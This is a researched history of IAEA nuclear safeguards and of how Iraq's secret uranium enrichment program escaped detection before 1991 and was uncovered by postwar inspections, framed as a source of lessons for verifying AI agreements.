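# Detecting undeclared nuclear activity, from Iraq in 1991 to the Additional Protocol, and the lesson for AI agreements

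## How nuclear inspections worked before 1991

Nuclear safeguards are the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, uses to check that states do not turn nuclear material into weapons. They began in the early 1960s as checks on single reactors and grew during the 1970s to cover the whole civilian nuclear industry of most countries. Until 1991, inspectors spent nearly all their effort checking what each state reported about itself. That year they found a large weapons program in Iraq that the government had never reported, part of it in buildings next to those they had been visiting. The IAEA and its member states then spent six years working out how to look for undeclared nuclear activity.

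People who design agreements to limit AI study this history because they face the same problem. Inspectors can check the data centers a state declares, but they learn very little from doing so about any it hides. The nuclear case provides decades of evidence on which remedies states will accept and which of those detect hidden activity.

### Two routes to weapon material

A nuclear explosive needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a state has to manufacture whichever it uses. Uranium from the ground contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that readily sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The first route is enrichment, in which a plant raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need only a few percent. The IAEA classifies uranium as highly enriched at 20% or above, and weapons typically use about 90%.

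The second route uses a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons and decays into plutonium-239. A reprocessing plant then chemically separates the plutonium from the spent fuel.

Both routes use the same technology as civilian nuclear power, which is why states wanted inspections. In a 1983 booklet on the aims and limits of its safeguards, the IAEA said that ten or more countries had acquired enrichment technology and that twenty to twenty-five could probably reprocess spent fuel. It did not expect embargoes to keep those numbers down for long.

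### The treaty and the model agreement

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since March 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In return, the treaty affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties, including those five, commit to negotiating toward disarmament. By the end of 1982, the treaty had 118 parties without nuclear weapons, including Iraq, and 39 of them had significant nuclear activities.

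The IAEA was founded in 1957, before the treaty existed, and made its first inspection under its own safeguards system in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. Its early agreements covered particular reactors or shipments. The treaty required much wider safeguards, so a committee of member states negotiated a model text between June 1970 and March 1971. The IAEA published it as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists know by its document number, INFCIRC/153. An agreement based on this model is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

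The negotiators built the model around nuclear material rather than weapons research or machinery. They saw getting the material as the main hurdle to getting a bomb, according to Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history from Brookhaven National Laboratory. The IAEA noted in 1983 that most nuclear material, unlike poison gas or bacteria, is easy to detect and measure accurately.

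### Keeping the books

The procedure starts with a declaration. Within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect, the state sends the IAEA an initial report on all nuclear material covered by the agreement. It also provides design information on each facility, covering its purpose, capacity, location, general layout, and how material flows through it.

The IAEA uses the design information to define material balance areas, zones small enough that the operator can measure everything entering or leaving. It also picks the "strategic points" where inspectors will work, places where measurements, seals and cameras together give enough information to follow the material. The state and the IAEA list these points in the Subsidiary Arrangements, a detailed annex to the agreement.

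From then on the operator keeps accounts and the state reports every change in stock, within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. At intervals the operator also takes a physical inventory, and the comparison of the two gives the central figure of the whole system:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − stock actually found

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg, and finds 519 kg at the end of the year. According to its records, it should have 520 kg, so 1 kg is unaccounted for. The inspectors must judge whether measurement error can explain the gap. Under the agreement, the IAEA must state the unaccounted-for amount for each area, with its limits of accuracy.

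Inspectors tested these accounts by comparing the state's reports with the operator's records, counting items, making their own measurements and taking samples. They relied on seals and cameras between visits. At a reactor, much of the work was counting, and the IAEA aimed to detect even one missing fuel assembly. Plants that handled powders, liquids and gases were harder to check because inspectors had to measure the material instead of counting it, and every measurement has some error.

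The IAEA's model text keeps the burden on states light. It allows 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor. It requires 24 hours' notice before a routine visit to a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at most other places. However, inspectors may make some routine visits unannounced. The IAEA must ask for "only the minimum amount of information" its task requires.

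### How much, and how soon

The formal aim of safeguards is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", along with deterring diversion through the risk of early detection. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use for weapons or for purposes unknown. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of contained uranium-235, or roughly 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment. Both figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they are larger than the minimum mass for a chain reaction.

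Whether detection is timely depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The glossary's estimates are seven to ten days for material already in metal form, one to three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for uranium enriched below 20%. Inspectors therefore visit more often where the material would take less time to convert.

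The 8 kg figure is open to dispute. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium, based on different assumptions about the adversary. Adopting that number would require the IAEA to carry out about twice as many inspections on a budget that Moore considers chronically short, so member states also treat the threshold as a political matter. Moore's argument is reasonable for material that might go missing from declared stocks, but a lower threshold would not help inspectors find a plant they don't know about.

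### Correct and complete

An auditor counts every crate in a company's warehouse and finds that the total matches the ledger. If the company owns a second warehouse that the ledger omits, the count is still accurate, but the auditor doesn't know how much the company owns.

Inspectors call a state's declaration correct if what the state has declared is true, and complete if the state has declared everything it had to. Material accounting tests correctness but not completeness, because the accounts can balance perfectly in every declared area no matter how much undeclared material there is elsewhere.

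The comprehensive safeguards agreement legally covered both declared and undeclared nuclear material from the start. Its first paragraph requires the state to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful programs, and its second gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all of it. The drafters rejected a proposal to limit inspectors to the material a state reported. The weakness was in the procedures set out in the second part of the agreement, almost all of which start from something the state has already declared, whether an inventory, a design or an agreed measuring point.

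Rosenthal and colleagues blame both the gaps that negotiators' compromises left in the text and the IAEA's later practices, which were narrower than the text allowed. The IAEA looked for undeclared production at declared facilities, particularly research reactors, but did not try to establish whether a state had undeclared material elsewhere. On its *Additional Protocol* page, the IAEA now concedes that it was poorly equipped to detect undeclared activity, but maintains that safeguards on declared material had worked well.

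The record supports the second claim. Rosenthal and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they knew of no significant diversion of nuclear material under a treaty safeguards agreement, and they credited the strength of the accounting. But governments that expected inspections at declared sites may simply have used undeclared ones instead. The IAEA's 1983 booklet lists an "unsafeguarded fuel cycle" among the options of a state that wants weapons and fears detection, but adds only that this would be a breach for a treaty party. The booklet also describes Iraq as abiding by its safeguards obligations, though inspectors could routinely verify only the material Iraq had declared.

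### What the procedures left out

The most obvious gap was in access. For routine inspections, the agreement gives inspectors access "only to the strategic points" and to the accounting records. At a research center with three declared facilities and dozens of other buildings, they could visit agreed spots inside the three facilities but had no routine right to enter the other buildings. Inspectors verifying the initial report could also go to any location where the report or their own work indicated nuclear material, but this wider access ended once the two sides had agreed on the strategic points.

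Uranium could also stay out of the accounts during mining and early processing. The full procedures apply only once it is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, and they don't cover mines or ore-processing plants. A state had to report imports and exports of ore concentrate, the "yellowcake" that mills produce, but not concentrate that it mined and milled for its own use. It could also ask the IAEA to exempt up to ten tonnes of natural uranium from safeguards, which is the amount the IAEA counts as one significant quantity of that material. Rosenthal and colleagues defend some of these limits as essential in 1970, when the system had to be affordable and focus on the material that mattered most. The technical case for them weakened as enrichment and plutonium processing became cheaper and easier to obtain.

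The agreement did not require states to report trade in equipment. The treaty forbids states to export specially designed nuclear equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless the material it handles will be under safeguards. An exporter could assume that a buyer in the treaty would meet this condition, because the buyer had already promised to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. There seemed to be no need to tell the IAEA about the sale. But this reasoning assumed that the buyer had declared all its material, which somebody should have been checking.

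States also did not have to report research that used no nuclear material, even when the work was specialized enough to reveal an enrichment program. For example, engineers developing gas centrifuges, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium, make and test rotors long before they introduce any uranium.

The last gap was the deadline for reporting a new plant. Under the model agreement, a state provides design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, with the exact timing left to the Subsidiary Arrangements. Until the IAEA's governing board changed it in 1992, the standard wording there set the limit at 180 days before the material entered the plant. That gave the IAEA enough time to plan inspections of a plant the state meant to declare. But a state that meant to hide a plant could build and equip it while remaining in full compliance. Because the deadline depended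 on an arrival date the state itself chose, inspectors who found a finished but empty plant could not have called it a violation.

### The special inspection

The agreement did give the IAEA one power that went beyond these limits. Under paragraph 73, the IAEA may make a special inspection if it considers that the information from the state, including the state's explanations and the results of routine visits, is "not adequate" for it to fulfil its responsibilities. Those responsibilities cover all nuclear material, so a special inspection could in principle take inspectors to a site the state had never mentioned.

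The procedure for getting extra access was slow and public. The IAEA's text requires the agency and the state to consult first, and provides for extra access "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the dispute can go to arbitration or to the Board of Governors, the body of member states that oversees the IAEA. The Board may decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without delay. If the Board then finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons, it can report the state to the UN Security Council.

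A director general who sought a special inspection was in effect telling the Board that a member government might be hiding nuclear material. Rosenthal and colleagues write that special inspections came to be seen as confrontational, a step to take only with a compelling case. But much of the evidence for such a case would be in places inspectors could not enter. The agreement also offered little between routine and special inspections, so inspectors had no ordinary, low-key way to ask to see a building next to the one they were inspecting.

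The IAEA hardly ever used its power to conduct special inspections. Rosenthal and colleagues count only one before 1993, when the IAEA demanded one in North Korea and North Korea refused. The earlier inspection took place in 1992 at the request of Romania's new government, which wanted the IAEA to look into unreported plutonium experiments from the Ceausescu years, according to the Washington Institute. A government planning a secret program in the 1980s would have had little reason to fear a special inspection.

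## Iraq's hidden program in the 1980s and why inspectors missed it

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, twice a year. They checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage building. During the same decade, Iraq set up a secret program to enrich uranium for weapons and did much of the early work elsewhere on the same site.

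### From a bombed reactor to enrichment

In 1976 Iraq bought the Osirak research reactor from France. Israel bombed it in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start, believing Iraq would use it to make plutonium for weapons. Iraq denied this, but its scientists had calculated in 1979 that the reactor could yield up to 2 kg of plutonium a year, according to Albright, a physicist who took part in the later inspections (*Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, 1997).

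Iraq looked for a replacement reactor but soon realized that nobody would sell it one. It then planned to build its own in secret, but let that project lapse in 1988. Most of the money went to enrichment. In late 1981 the leadership created an Office of Studies and Development to work on enrichment, under Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, a British-trained physicist. The leadership also decided to keep any work outside safeguards strictly secret.

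Jaffar later told inspectors that the enrichment program could not have gone ahead without the Israeli attack, but he had an obvious interest in blaming Israel. Iraqi documents and Khidhir Hamza, a former senior official in the program, date the first related research to the 1970s, before the attack. The bombing probably turned exploratory research into a funded program and gave Iraq a strong reason to hide it.

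Iraq did not separate uranium isotopes until January 1986, more than four years after the decision. In April 1987 it hired a Yugoslav firm to build a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Later that year it decided to build a copy at Ash Sharqat, using only Iraqi workers, so that one plant might survive if an enemy found and destroyed the other. By Iraq's account, it formally decided to build nuclear weapons in 1988 and planned to have the first by the summer of 1991.

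### How large the program was

In July 1992 *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by two of the inspectors, Davis and Kay, valued the program's equipment and labor over the past decade at $5 billion to $10 billion and put its workforce at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. The cost is very uncertain. Davis and Kay gave $2 billion to $3 billion for the Tarmiya enrichment plant alone, while an Iraqi document seized by inspectors allots about $165 million to the plant's buildings and power supply, excluding the enrichment machines. Albright, who wrote after Iraq had handed over many more documents, says only that enrichment cost more than $1 billion.

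The work was spread over many sites, and Tuwaitha was the only one of the main ones that IAEA inspectors visited before the war.

| Site | Purpose | State in January 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha | Declared reactors; undeclared research on enrichment, uranium chemistry and plutonium | Operating |
| Tarmiya | Main enrichment plant | 8 of 90 planned machines installed |
| Ash Sharqat | Copy of Tarmiya | Buildings 80–90% complete, no machines |
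| Al Jesira | Uranium compounds to feed the enrichment machines | Operating |
| Rashdiya | Gas centrifuge development | Operating |
| Al Furat | Gas centrifuge production | Under construction |
| Al Atheer | Weapon development and manufacture | Construction well advanced |
| Al Qaim | Uranium concentrate from phosphate ore | Over 100 tonnes produced |

Iraq tried at least five ways to enrich uranium and relied most on electromagnetic separation, the oldest of them. In 1989 it gave up on gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers. Its laser research achieved little, while its work on chemical methods was approaching the pilot stage. Iraq started a centrifuge program in 1987 and made quick progress from 1988, when German experts supplied secret drawings, technical reports and parts, but it was still testing single machines in January 1991.

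### Why Iraq chose calutrons

A calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them in a beam through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more than that of uranium-238, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. Each machine produces very little, so a plant needs dozens of them, a great deal of electricity and a large staff. The United States used calutrons to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. It switched to gaseous diffusion soon after the war and later declassified much of the calutron technology.

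This history was an advantage for Iraq in 1981. According to Albright, Iraqi planners noted that the open literature described the method well and that the main equipment was not on any international export control list. Their own engineers could also build the prototypes. The machines have few fast-moving parts, and one machine can break down without stopping the others. The planners knew the method would be expensive and would waste uranium, but Iraq had plenty of cheap electricity and was not trying to compete with commercial suppliers.

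Foreign experts had judged calutrons by commercial standards. The United States and Russia both thought that no country would use such outdated technology for a bomb, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Intelligence agencies also assumed that they would detect early any project that was so large and used so much electricity. These beliefs left little reason to search. Davis and Kay call the oversight a major error, shared by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. Some specialists still found it hard to accept that Iraq had used calutrons after inspectors had begun to uncover the machines.

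In *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, Thorne (1992), a former member of the IAEA's postwar inspection group for Iraq, objected to calling the method "obsolete". Thorne argued that computers and decades of work on particle accelerators could transform it for a state that did not mind the cost. Iraq's results were much poorer than this argument suggests. Still, the skeptics had confused whether the method was a good way to enrich uranium with whether a government would choose it.

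### What Iraq had produced by 1991

Iraq declared that its machines at Tuwaitha had made about 640 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 7.2%, and that those at Tarmiya had made about 685 grams. Albright gives the average enrichment at Tarmiya as 4%, while the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* gives 3%.

These two batches together held about 70 grams of uranium-235. Iraq's target for a first weapon was 15 kg of uranium at 93% enrichment, which contains about 14 kg of uranium-235. So after nine years Iraq had collected about half a percent of the uranium-235 it wanted for a first weapon, nearly all of it at an enrichment level suited to power reactors. Only 7.3 grams exceeded 20% enrichment. Hamza said the program made this small amount partly to quiet Jaffar's critics at home.

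Estimates of Iraq's progress differ over how well its enrichment machines would have worked. Davis and Kay thought Tarmiya, working as designed, could have made 15 to 30 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, and that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough for a bomb. They acknowledged nobody knew whether Iraq could get all the machines running at that level. Albright later went through the plant's monthly progress reports and found constant breakdowns. In November 1990, Tarmiya's best month, its eight machines performed at about 5% of their design value. Albright concluded that Iraq could not have had its first 15 kg before mid-1993 using natural uranium, or before 1992 using a stock of partly enriched uranium that it had failed to buy. The actual dates would probably have been at least a year or two later.

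Other assessments fall in the same range. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) assumed that a first device made from Iraq's own uranium would not have been ready before late 1992. In April 1992 the IAEA had consulted weapon designers from the United States, Britain, France and Russia, who reportedly thought that bottlenecks could have delayed a working bomb by at least three years, according to *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. Albright's dates deserve the most weight because they rest on production records. The shorter estimates assumed either that the machines would work as planned or that Iraq was describing them accurately. Even on the longer estimates, Iraq would have had a bomb in the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait, and the inspections at Tuwaitha would not have stopped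 it.

### The 1990 plan to seize reactor fuel

Iraq had weapon-usable uranium, all of it under safeguards. The highly enriched fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for its two research reactors contained more than 40 kg of uranium-235. In mid-August 1990, about two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait, its leaders ordered their scientists to make a bomb from this fuel within six months. The plan was to extract the uranium chemically, enrich part of it further in a small set of centrifuges, and build a single device.

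By December 1990 Iraq had installed the chemical equipment at Tuwaitha. It hoped to extract 26 kg of highly enriched uranium within two or three months, according to the Wisconsin Project. The centrifuges were much further behind, and by 1996 inspectors had found no sign that Iraq had made practical progress in assembling them. Allied bombing wrecked the chemical equipment in January 1991. Inspectors later thought Iraq might have finished a device in the second half of 1991 if it had solved certain technical problems. Iraqi scientists said they could not have assembled one before the end of 1992.

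When IAEA inspectors returned in May 1991, they accounted for all the fuel. For four years, this looked like evidence that inspections had protected the declared material. Then Hussein Kamel, the minister who had supervised the weapons programs, defected in August 1995, and Iraq admitted that it had planned to divert the fuel. That October, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that Iraq had spared the fuel because it had lost the equipment to process it, not out of respect for its legal commitments.

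The episode suggests that inspections deter only to a limited extent. Until August 1990, they seem to have deterred Iraq from using its larger declared stocks. A 1987 Iraqi study of how to speed up production at Tarmiya assumed a supply of 1.7 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, almost exactly the amount of Italian-supplied uranium that Iraq held under safeguards. Albright thinks the study strongly implies a plan to divert this uranium, but Iraq never did so. Inspections made the declared material risky to use, and Iraq spent heavily on a separate supply.

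After the invasion of Kuwait, the risk of exposure deterred Iraq much less, because it already faced sanctions and the prospect of war. If inspectors came every six months and Iraq needed two or three months to extract the uranium, it could also finish between visits. Prompt detection would have warned other governments, but it would have deterred Iraq only if it still had something to lose from being caught.

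### Failures of law

Iraq broke its safeguards agreement, but the safeguards rules also made the violations hard to find, starting at Tuwaitha. The agreed inspection points there were all inside declared areas, which by Thorne's estimate covered little more than a quarter of the site.

Before the war, Iraqi escorts took inspectors to only two or three facilities. Earth banks 30 to 40 meters high, which Iraq had raised against air attack, hid what lay behind them. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection after the war, describes these earlier visits in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from PNNL, a US national laboratory. In 1991 his team found a whole research area that safeguards inspectors had never entered, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities*. Iraq had done most of its secret development work there. Its scientists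 had run calutrons, made uranium compounds to feed them, and separated small amounts of plutonium, all within a site that the IAEA visited twice a year.

The IAEA had no routine access to sites where Iraq had declared no nuclear material. Iraq was clearly in breach at Tarmiya and Al Jesira, where it was already processing uranium. But Ash Sharqat, Al Furat and Al Atheer had not yet received nuclear material, so under the 180-day rule Iraq had no firm duty to report them, as Rosenthal and colleagues point out. Nor did it have to report the concentrate it made for its own use at Al Qaim. An inspector who learned of these last four sites in 1990 might not have been able to show that any of them was illegal.

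The IAEA also had no record of Iraq's equipment imports. Foreign suppliers provided designs and machinery for the uranium plant at Al Jesira, special power supplies for the calutrons, and a large number of centrifuge parts. Rosenthal and colleagues believe the lack of export reports helped keep the program hidden for so long.

Reporting might have made less difference for calutrons. Iraq's state electricity company ordered the iron cores of the magnets from a European foundry, which cast them in rough form, and Iraqi plants machined them to their final shape. A duty to report specially designed nuclear equipment would not have covered a rough iron casting. Davis and Kay leave open whether the sheer quantity of ordinary vacuum parts and electronics that Iraq bought should have alerted anyone.

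The record is less clear on whether Iraq declared its imported uranium. Thorne writes that Iraq admitted in July 1991 to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, some of it from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. Rosenthal and colleagues say that Iraq had properly declared its large imports of ore concentrate from Niger and Portugal. If Thorne is right, the existing rules did require Iraq to report some of this uranium, and the IAEA had no independent way to detect the omission.

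### Failures of practice

The IAEA also made little use of the powers it had. The press had speculated about secret nuclear work in Iraq for years, but the agency did not systematically review published information about any country. Its policy was not to work with intelligence services, and Davis and Kay think it would probably have turned down any information those services offered. It rarely went back to check whether a facility still matched the design the state had submitted. Inspectors could have wiped surfaces in the buildings they visited and analyzed the dust for traces of enrichment, but the IAEA first did this in Iraq after the war.

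The IAEA never asked for a special inspection in Iraq. According to Davis and Kay, there is no record that any treaty member asked for one or offered evidence that might have justified it. The IAEA can fairly say it had no case to take to its Board, but it had not been looking for one, and it knew that most of the buildings at Tuwaitha were outside its view.

Iraq even misused a reactor under inspection. In 1989 and early 1990, it practiced making plutonium by placing undeclared uranium in the Soviet-built reactor at Tuwaitha. It could predict when IAEA inspectors would come, so it did this in separate periods between their visits. It extracted about 3 grams of plutonium from this uranium and another 3 grams from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. The total was far below a significant quantity, but the misuse weakens the IAEA's claim that safeguards had worked well on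 what states declared.

### Failures of intelligence

Some governments knew much more about Iraq's purchases than the IAEA did. In the year before the war, they were tracking and intercepting equipment on its way to the centrifuge program, but they gave the agency no evidence that would have helped it find a site. The West German government was suspicious enough by 1990 that a company there canceled a second round of training courses for Iraqi engineers. During the first round, some of the engineers had copied the layout of centrifuge piping in areas closed to them.

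Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that governments stayed silent partly because their evidence about purchases showed what Iraq was buying but not where the goods were going, and inspectors could not act without a location. They also suspect that the IAEA had quietly assumed governments would tell it about specific sites if a state ever cheated.

At least one government suspected Tarmiya before the war. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that a tip would have led to a special inspection, because the IAEA would have needed much stronger evidence to justify one. This suggests that the legal and intelligence failures reinforced each other. Governments had little reason to share secrets with an agency that could not follow up on them, and the agency could not build a case without their information.

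Overhead images showed a huge complex at Tarmiya, but analysts wrongly thought it might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. A military exclusion zone surrounded the site, but it had no air defenses or rings of fences to mark it as important, and Iraq had buried the power lines to hide how much electricity it used. Early in the war, a US aircraft diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets. The allies destroyed the site in large raids only after reconnaissance showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. No one identified its purpose until later in 1991, when veterans of the American calutron program studied photographs that inspectors had taken on the ground.

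Analysts could recognize what the power supply and building layout meant only if they were already considering calutrons, so more or sharper satellite pictures would probably not have solved this problem. Politics may also have dulled their interest. Davis and Kay mention that the United States leaned toward Iraq during its war with Iran in the 1980s.

### Whether anyone could have known

Andre Gsponer, a physicist based in Switzerland, has long argued that the calutron program should have surprised nobody. In 1979, when he was working at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, an Iraqi engineer came to ask how one experiment's large magnet was built. The engineer had been sent by Jaffar, who had done research at CERN. Gsponer concluded that Iraq wanted such magnets to enrich uranium. According to *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues,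 2008), he wrote a paper for the treaty's 1980 review conference warning that advances in electromagnetic separation could help weapons spread, and he named Iraq. The warning attracted no interest, and he stopped raising the matter in public until after the war.

The early date is plausible, since Hamza and Iraqi documents also put the first work in the 1970s. But a visit to ask about a magnet is weak evidence of a weapons program, and in 1979 Iraq had not yet decided to have one. The CERN physicist who met the engineer saw nothing unusual in the conversation and said the information was already public. A careful analyst could have added calutrons to the methods to watch for in Iraq, but could not have located Tarmiya, where construction began eight years after the visit.

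Erkman and colleagues conclude that Western governments never made an effective attempt to stop the program, and suggest that it was useful to them as a tool of foreign policy. In a 1995 newspaper interview that they reprint, Gsponer reasoned that intelligence agencies must have known about the program, because a few physicists did. This is hard to reconcile with the events of 1991, when the allies first struck Tarmiya with an aircraft diverted from another target, and the first inspectors sent there were told to look for centrifuges.

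## What inspectors uncovered in Iraq in 1991

The inspectors who returned to Iraq after the war had far wider rights than those who had visited Tuwaitha in the 1980s. Their authority came from the ceasefire terms that the UN Security Council set in *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted on April 3. Iraq accepted them three days later.

### Inspection as a ceasefire term

Resolution 687 banned Iraq from having nuclear weapons, the material for them, their components, and any research or manufacturing that supported them. Iraq had 15 days to declare everything it held in these categories. It then had to hand its weapon-usable material to the IAEA, admit inspectors and accept the destruction or removal of all prohibited items. Hiding an unfinished plant such as Al Atheer now broke the ceasefire terms, whereas before the war Iraq had no firm duty to report one.

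The Council also pressed Iraq to comply by ruling that it would keep its ban on Iraqi exports, including oil, until it agreed that Iraq had met all the disarmament terms. The formal ceasefire depended on Iraq's acceptance of the resolution, so Iraq risked another war if it expelled the inspectors.

Iraq was still obstructing the inspectors that summer, and on August 15 the Council set out their rights in Resolution 707. The Council demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure" of the weapons programs and immediate, unrestricted access to any area, facility, equipment, record or means of transport. It also ordered Iraq to halt all nuclear work except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. On October 11, Resolution 715 approved plans for long-term monitoring, which allowed the IAEA to arrive unannounced at sites it had never visited and interview staff at their workplaces.

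Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, the IAEA and the state agree in advance where inspectors may routinely go, and a government that refuses extra access can drag out the dispute. In Iraq, the Security Council had already decided the question of access. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first team, told reporters in Baghdad that "this is not a safeguard inspection", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Team in Iraq to Assess Nuclear Stockpile*. *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, by Dillon and Baute, who later headed the inspection effort, describes the access rights in the monitoring plan as "far beyond anything that a state would voluntarily concede".

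These rights were weaker in practice. The teams had the right to enter any facility and stop all movement in or out of it, but they had no armed UN escort, and Iraqi security forces controlled the surrounding area. Davis and Kay write that access depended on constant negotiation, support from the Security Council and taking carefully judged risks.

### The Action Team and UNSCOM

On April 15, IAEA director general Hans Blix created an Action Team to run the inspections. According to Thorne, it began as an office of six people with no budget of its own. Its head was Maurizio Zifferero, an Italian nuclear chemist who ran the IAEA's research department. Perricos directed operations, and David Kay handled administration and dealings with other agencies.

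For each mission, the office assembled a temporary team of IAEA inspectors and specialists on loan from governments. The IAEA's staff knew civilian nuclear plants well but needed help with bomb design and some enrichment methods, so the five nuclear-weapon states nominated experts. Interpreters, medics and bomb-disposal staff made up as much as half of a team. The early teams ranged from 18 to 45 people and could work for about two weeks before they were exhausted.

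Perricos recalls in the PNNL interviews that Zifferero wanted him to move to another floor. He refused because he thought the inspections should be run from the Department of Safeguards, whose staff already knew how to work as a team and assess what they found. He seems to have been right, since Thorne writes that the UN's chemical and missile teams, which had no such core of staff, took longer to get started.

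UNSCOM, the UN commission set up to deal with Iraq's other banned weapons, also had a formal role in the nuclear inspections. Resolution 687 required the IAEA to inspect the sites Iraq declared and any undeclared sites that UNSCOM, under the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, designated. Governments supplied leads from agents and overhead images, and the leaders of the two bodies decided which leads justified a mission.

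### April and May: empty buildings

In its first declaration, on April 18, Iraq denied having any weapon-usable nuclear material. The IAEA knew this was false because its own inspectors had been checking the highly enriched reactor fuel at Tuwaitha for years. It told Iraq to submit a new declaration. The second declaration, on April 27, covered 23 buildings at Tuwaitha, the uranium concentrate plant at Al Qaim and the material already under safeguards. It left out Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat, Al Atheer and the other main sites of the secret program, according to IAEA reports excerpted by the FAS in *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*.

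The first team, 34 people from 20 countries, began work in mid-May. Bombs had hit every important building at Tuwaitha. Half the team looked for the reactor fuel and soon found it. Iraqi staff had moved used fuel out at the height of the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland. They readily showed inspectors where it was.

The inspectors could not check all of this fuel equally well, according to the IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991). For about half of the used highly enriched fuel, they identified the fuel type and took radiation measurements. For another quarter, they counted the fuel elements and took measurements. They inferred the presence of the remaining 22% from radiation doses.

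The other half of the team examined the buildings, which Iraq had stripped of equipment and almost all records. Some buildings had suffered further damage after the bombing, and somebody had scattered rubble from elsewhere to cover traces of earlier work. The team could tell that Iraq was hiding something but could not prove what.

The electrical supplies were the best clues. Iraq said it had used one building at Tuwaitha to study plasmas and ion sources and to make magnets. The building had a 7.4-megawatt power supply, far more than such work would need. At Tarmiya, Iraq claimed to make electrical transformers. The main building there had a supply of more than 100 megawatts and a system of purified cooling water, but it had no means of shaping metal or winding coils, which a transformer factory needs. The team photographed the buildings, took samples and left without an explanation.

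### June: the trucks

The explanation came from a defector, who fled Iraq during the first team's visit and said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic enrichment project. Traces of uranium on the clothing of freed hostages were another clue. The American calutron veterans then recognized Tarmiya's layout in the team's photographs.

After the inspectors left, overhead images showed crews digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha and driving them away. More than 20 discs were visible on trucks, and another 50 to 80 trucks carried boxes under tarpaulins. The second team, which arrived on June 22, set out to find them.

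On June 23 the inspectors tried to enter a military site at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad. Guards turned them away, but the inspectors photographed boxes through the fence and heard heavy machinery starting up inside. The UN protested, and when Iraq let the inspectors in three days later, the site was empty.

On June 28 the inspectors arrived without warning at a military transport camp near Falluja. Iraq had had at least six hours' warning of every earlier inspection. Guards again refused entry but let some inspectors climb a water tower inside the fence. From the top they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back of the camp. Other team members drove 30 km around the camp, caught up with the convoy and photographed it. Iraqi security men fired shots, then stopped the photographers and searched them, but the photographers kept their film. The discs turned out to be the magnet poles of calutrons.

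Davis and Kay believe the Falluja inspection was the first made without notice under an international agreement. The two attempts show how much notice mattered. The inspectors had the same legal rights at both camps and were chasing the same equipment. Iraq used a three-day delay at Abu Ghraib to remove everything, but it had only minutes at Falluja, and some of the trucks left with their loads uncovered. Iraq later put together a substitute convoy, and the team spent two days documenting that it contained none of the items in the photographs.

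The team also inspected two workshops just outside the embankment around Tuwaitha. The war had not damaged them, but Iraq had emptied them and torn up parts of the concrete floor. An Iraqi officer said they were for truck maintenance, and officials later said they were a machine shop. One crane bore the name of the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, and one was strongly magnetized. The inspectors concluded that Iraq had tested calutron magnets there.

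### July: admission and a finding of non-compliance

After Falluja, a high-level UN mission that included Blix went to Baghdad to demand a full declaration. Pressure for tighter sanctions was growing, and on July 7 Iraq submitted its third declaration. It admitted enriching uranium with calutrons, working on centrifuges and chemical enrichment, and separating a little plutonium. It also revealed its large stock of unreported uranium, but still insisted that the work was peaceful and that it had complied with the treaty.

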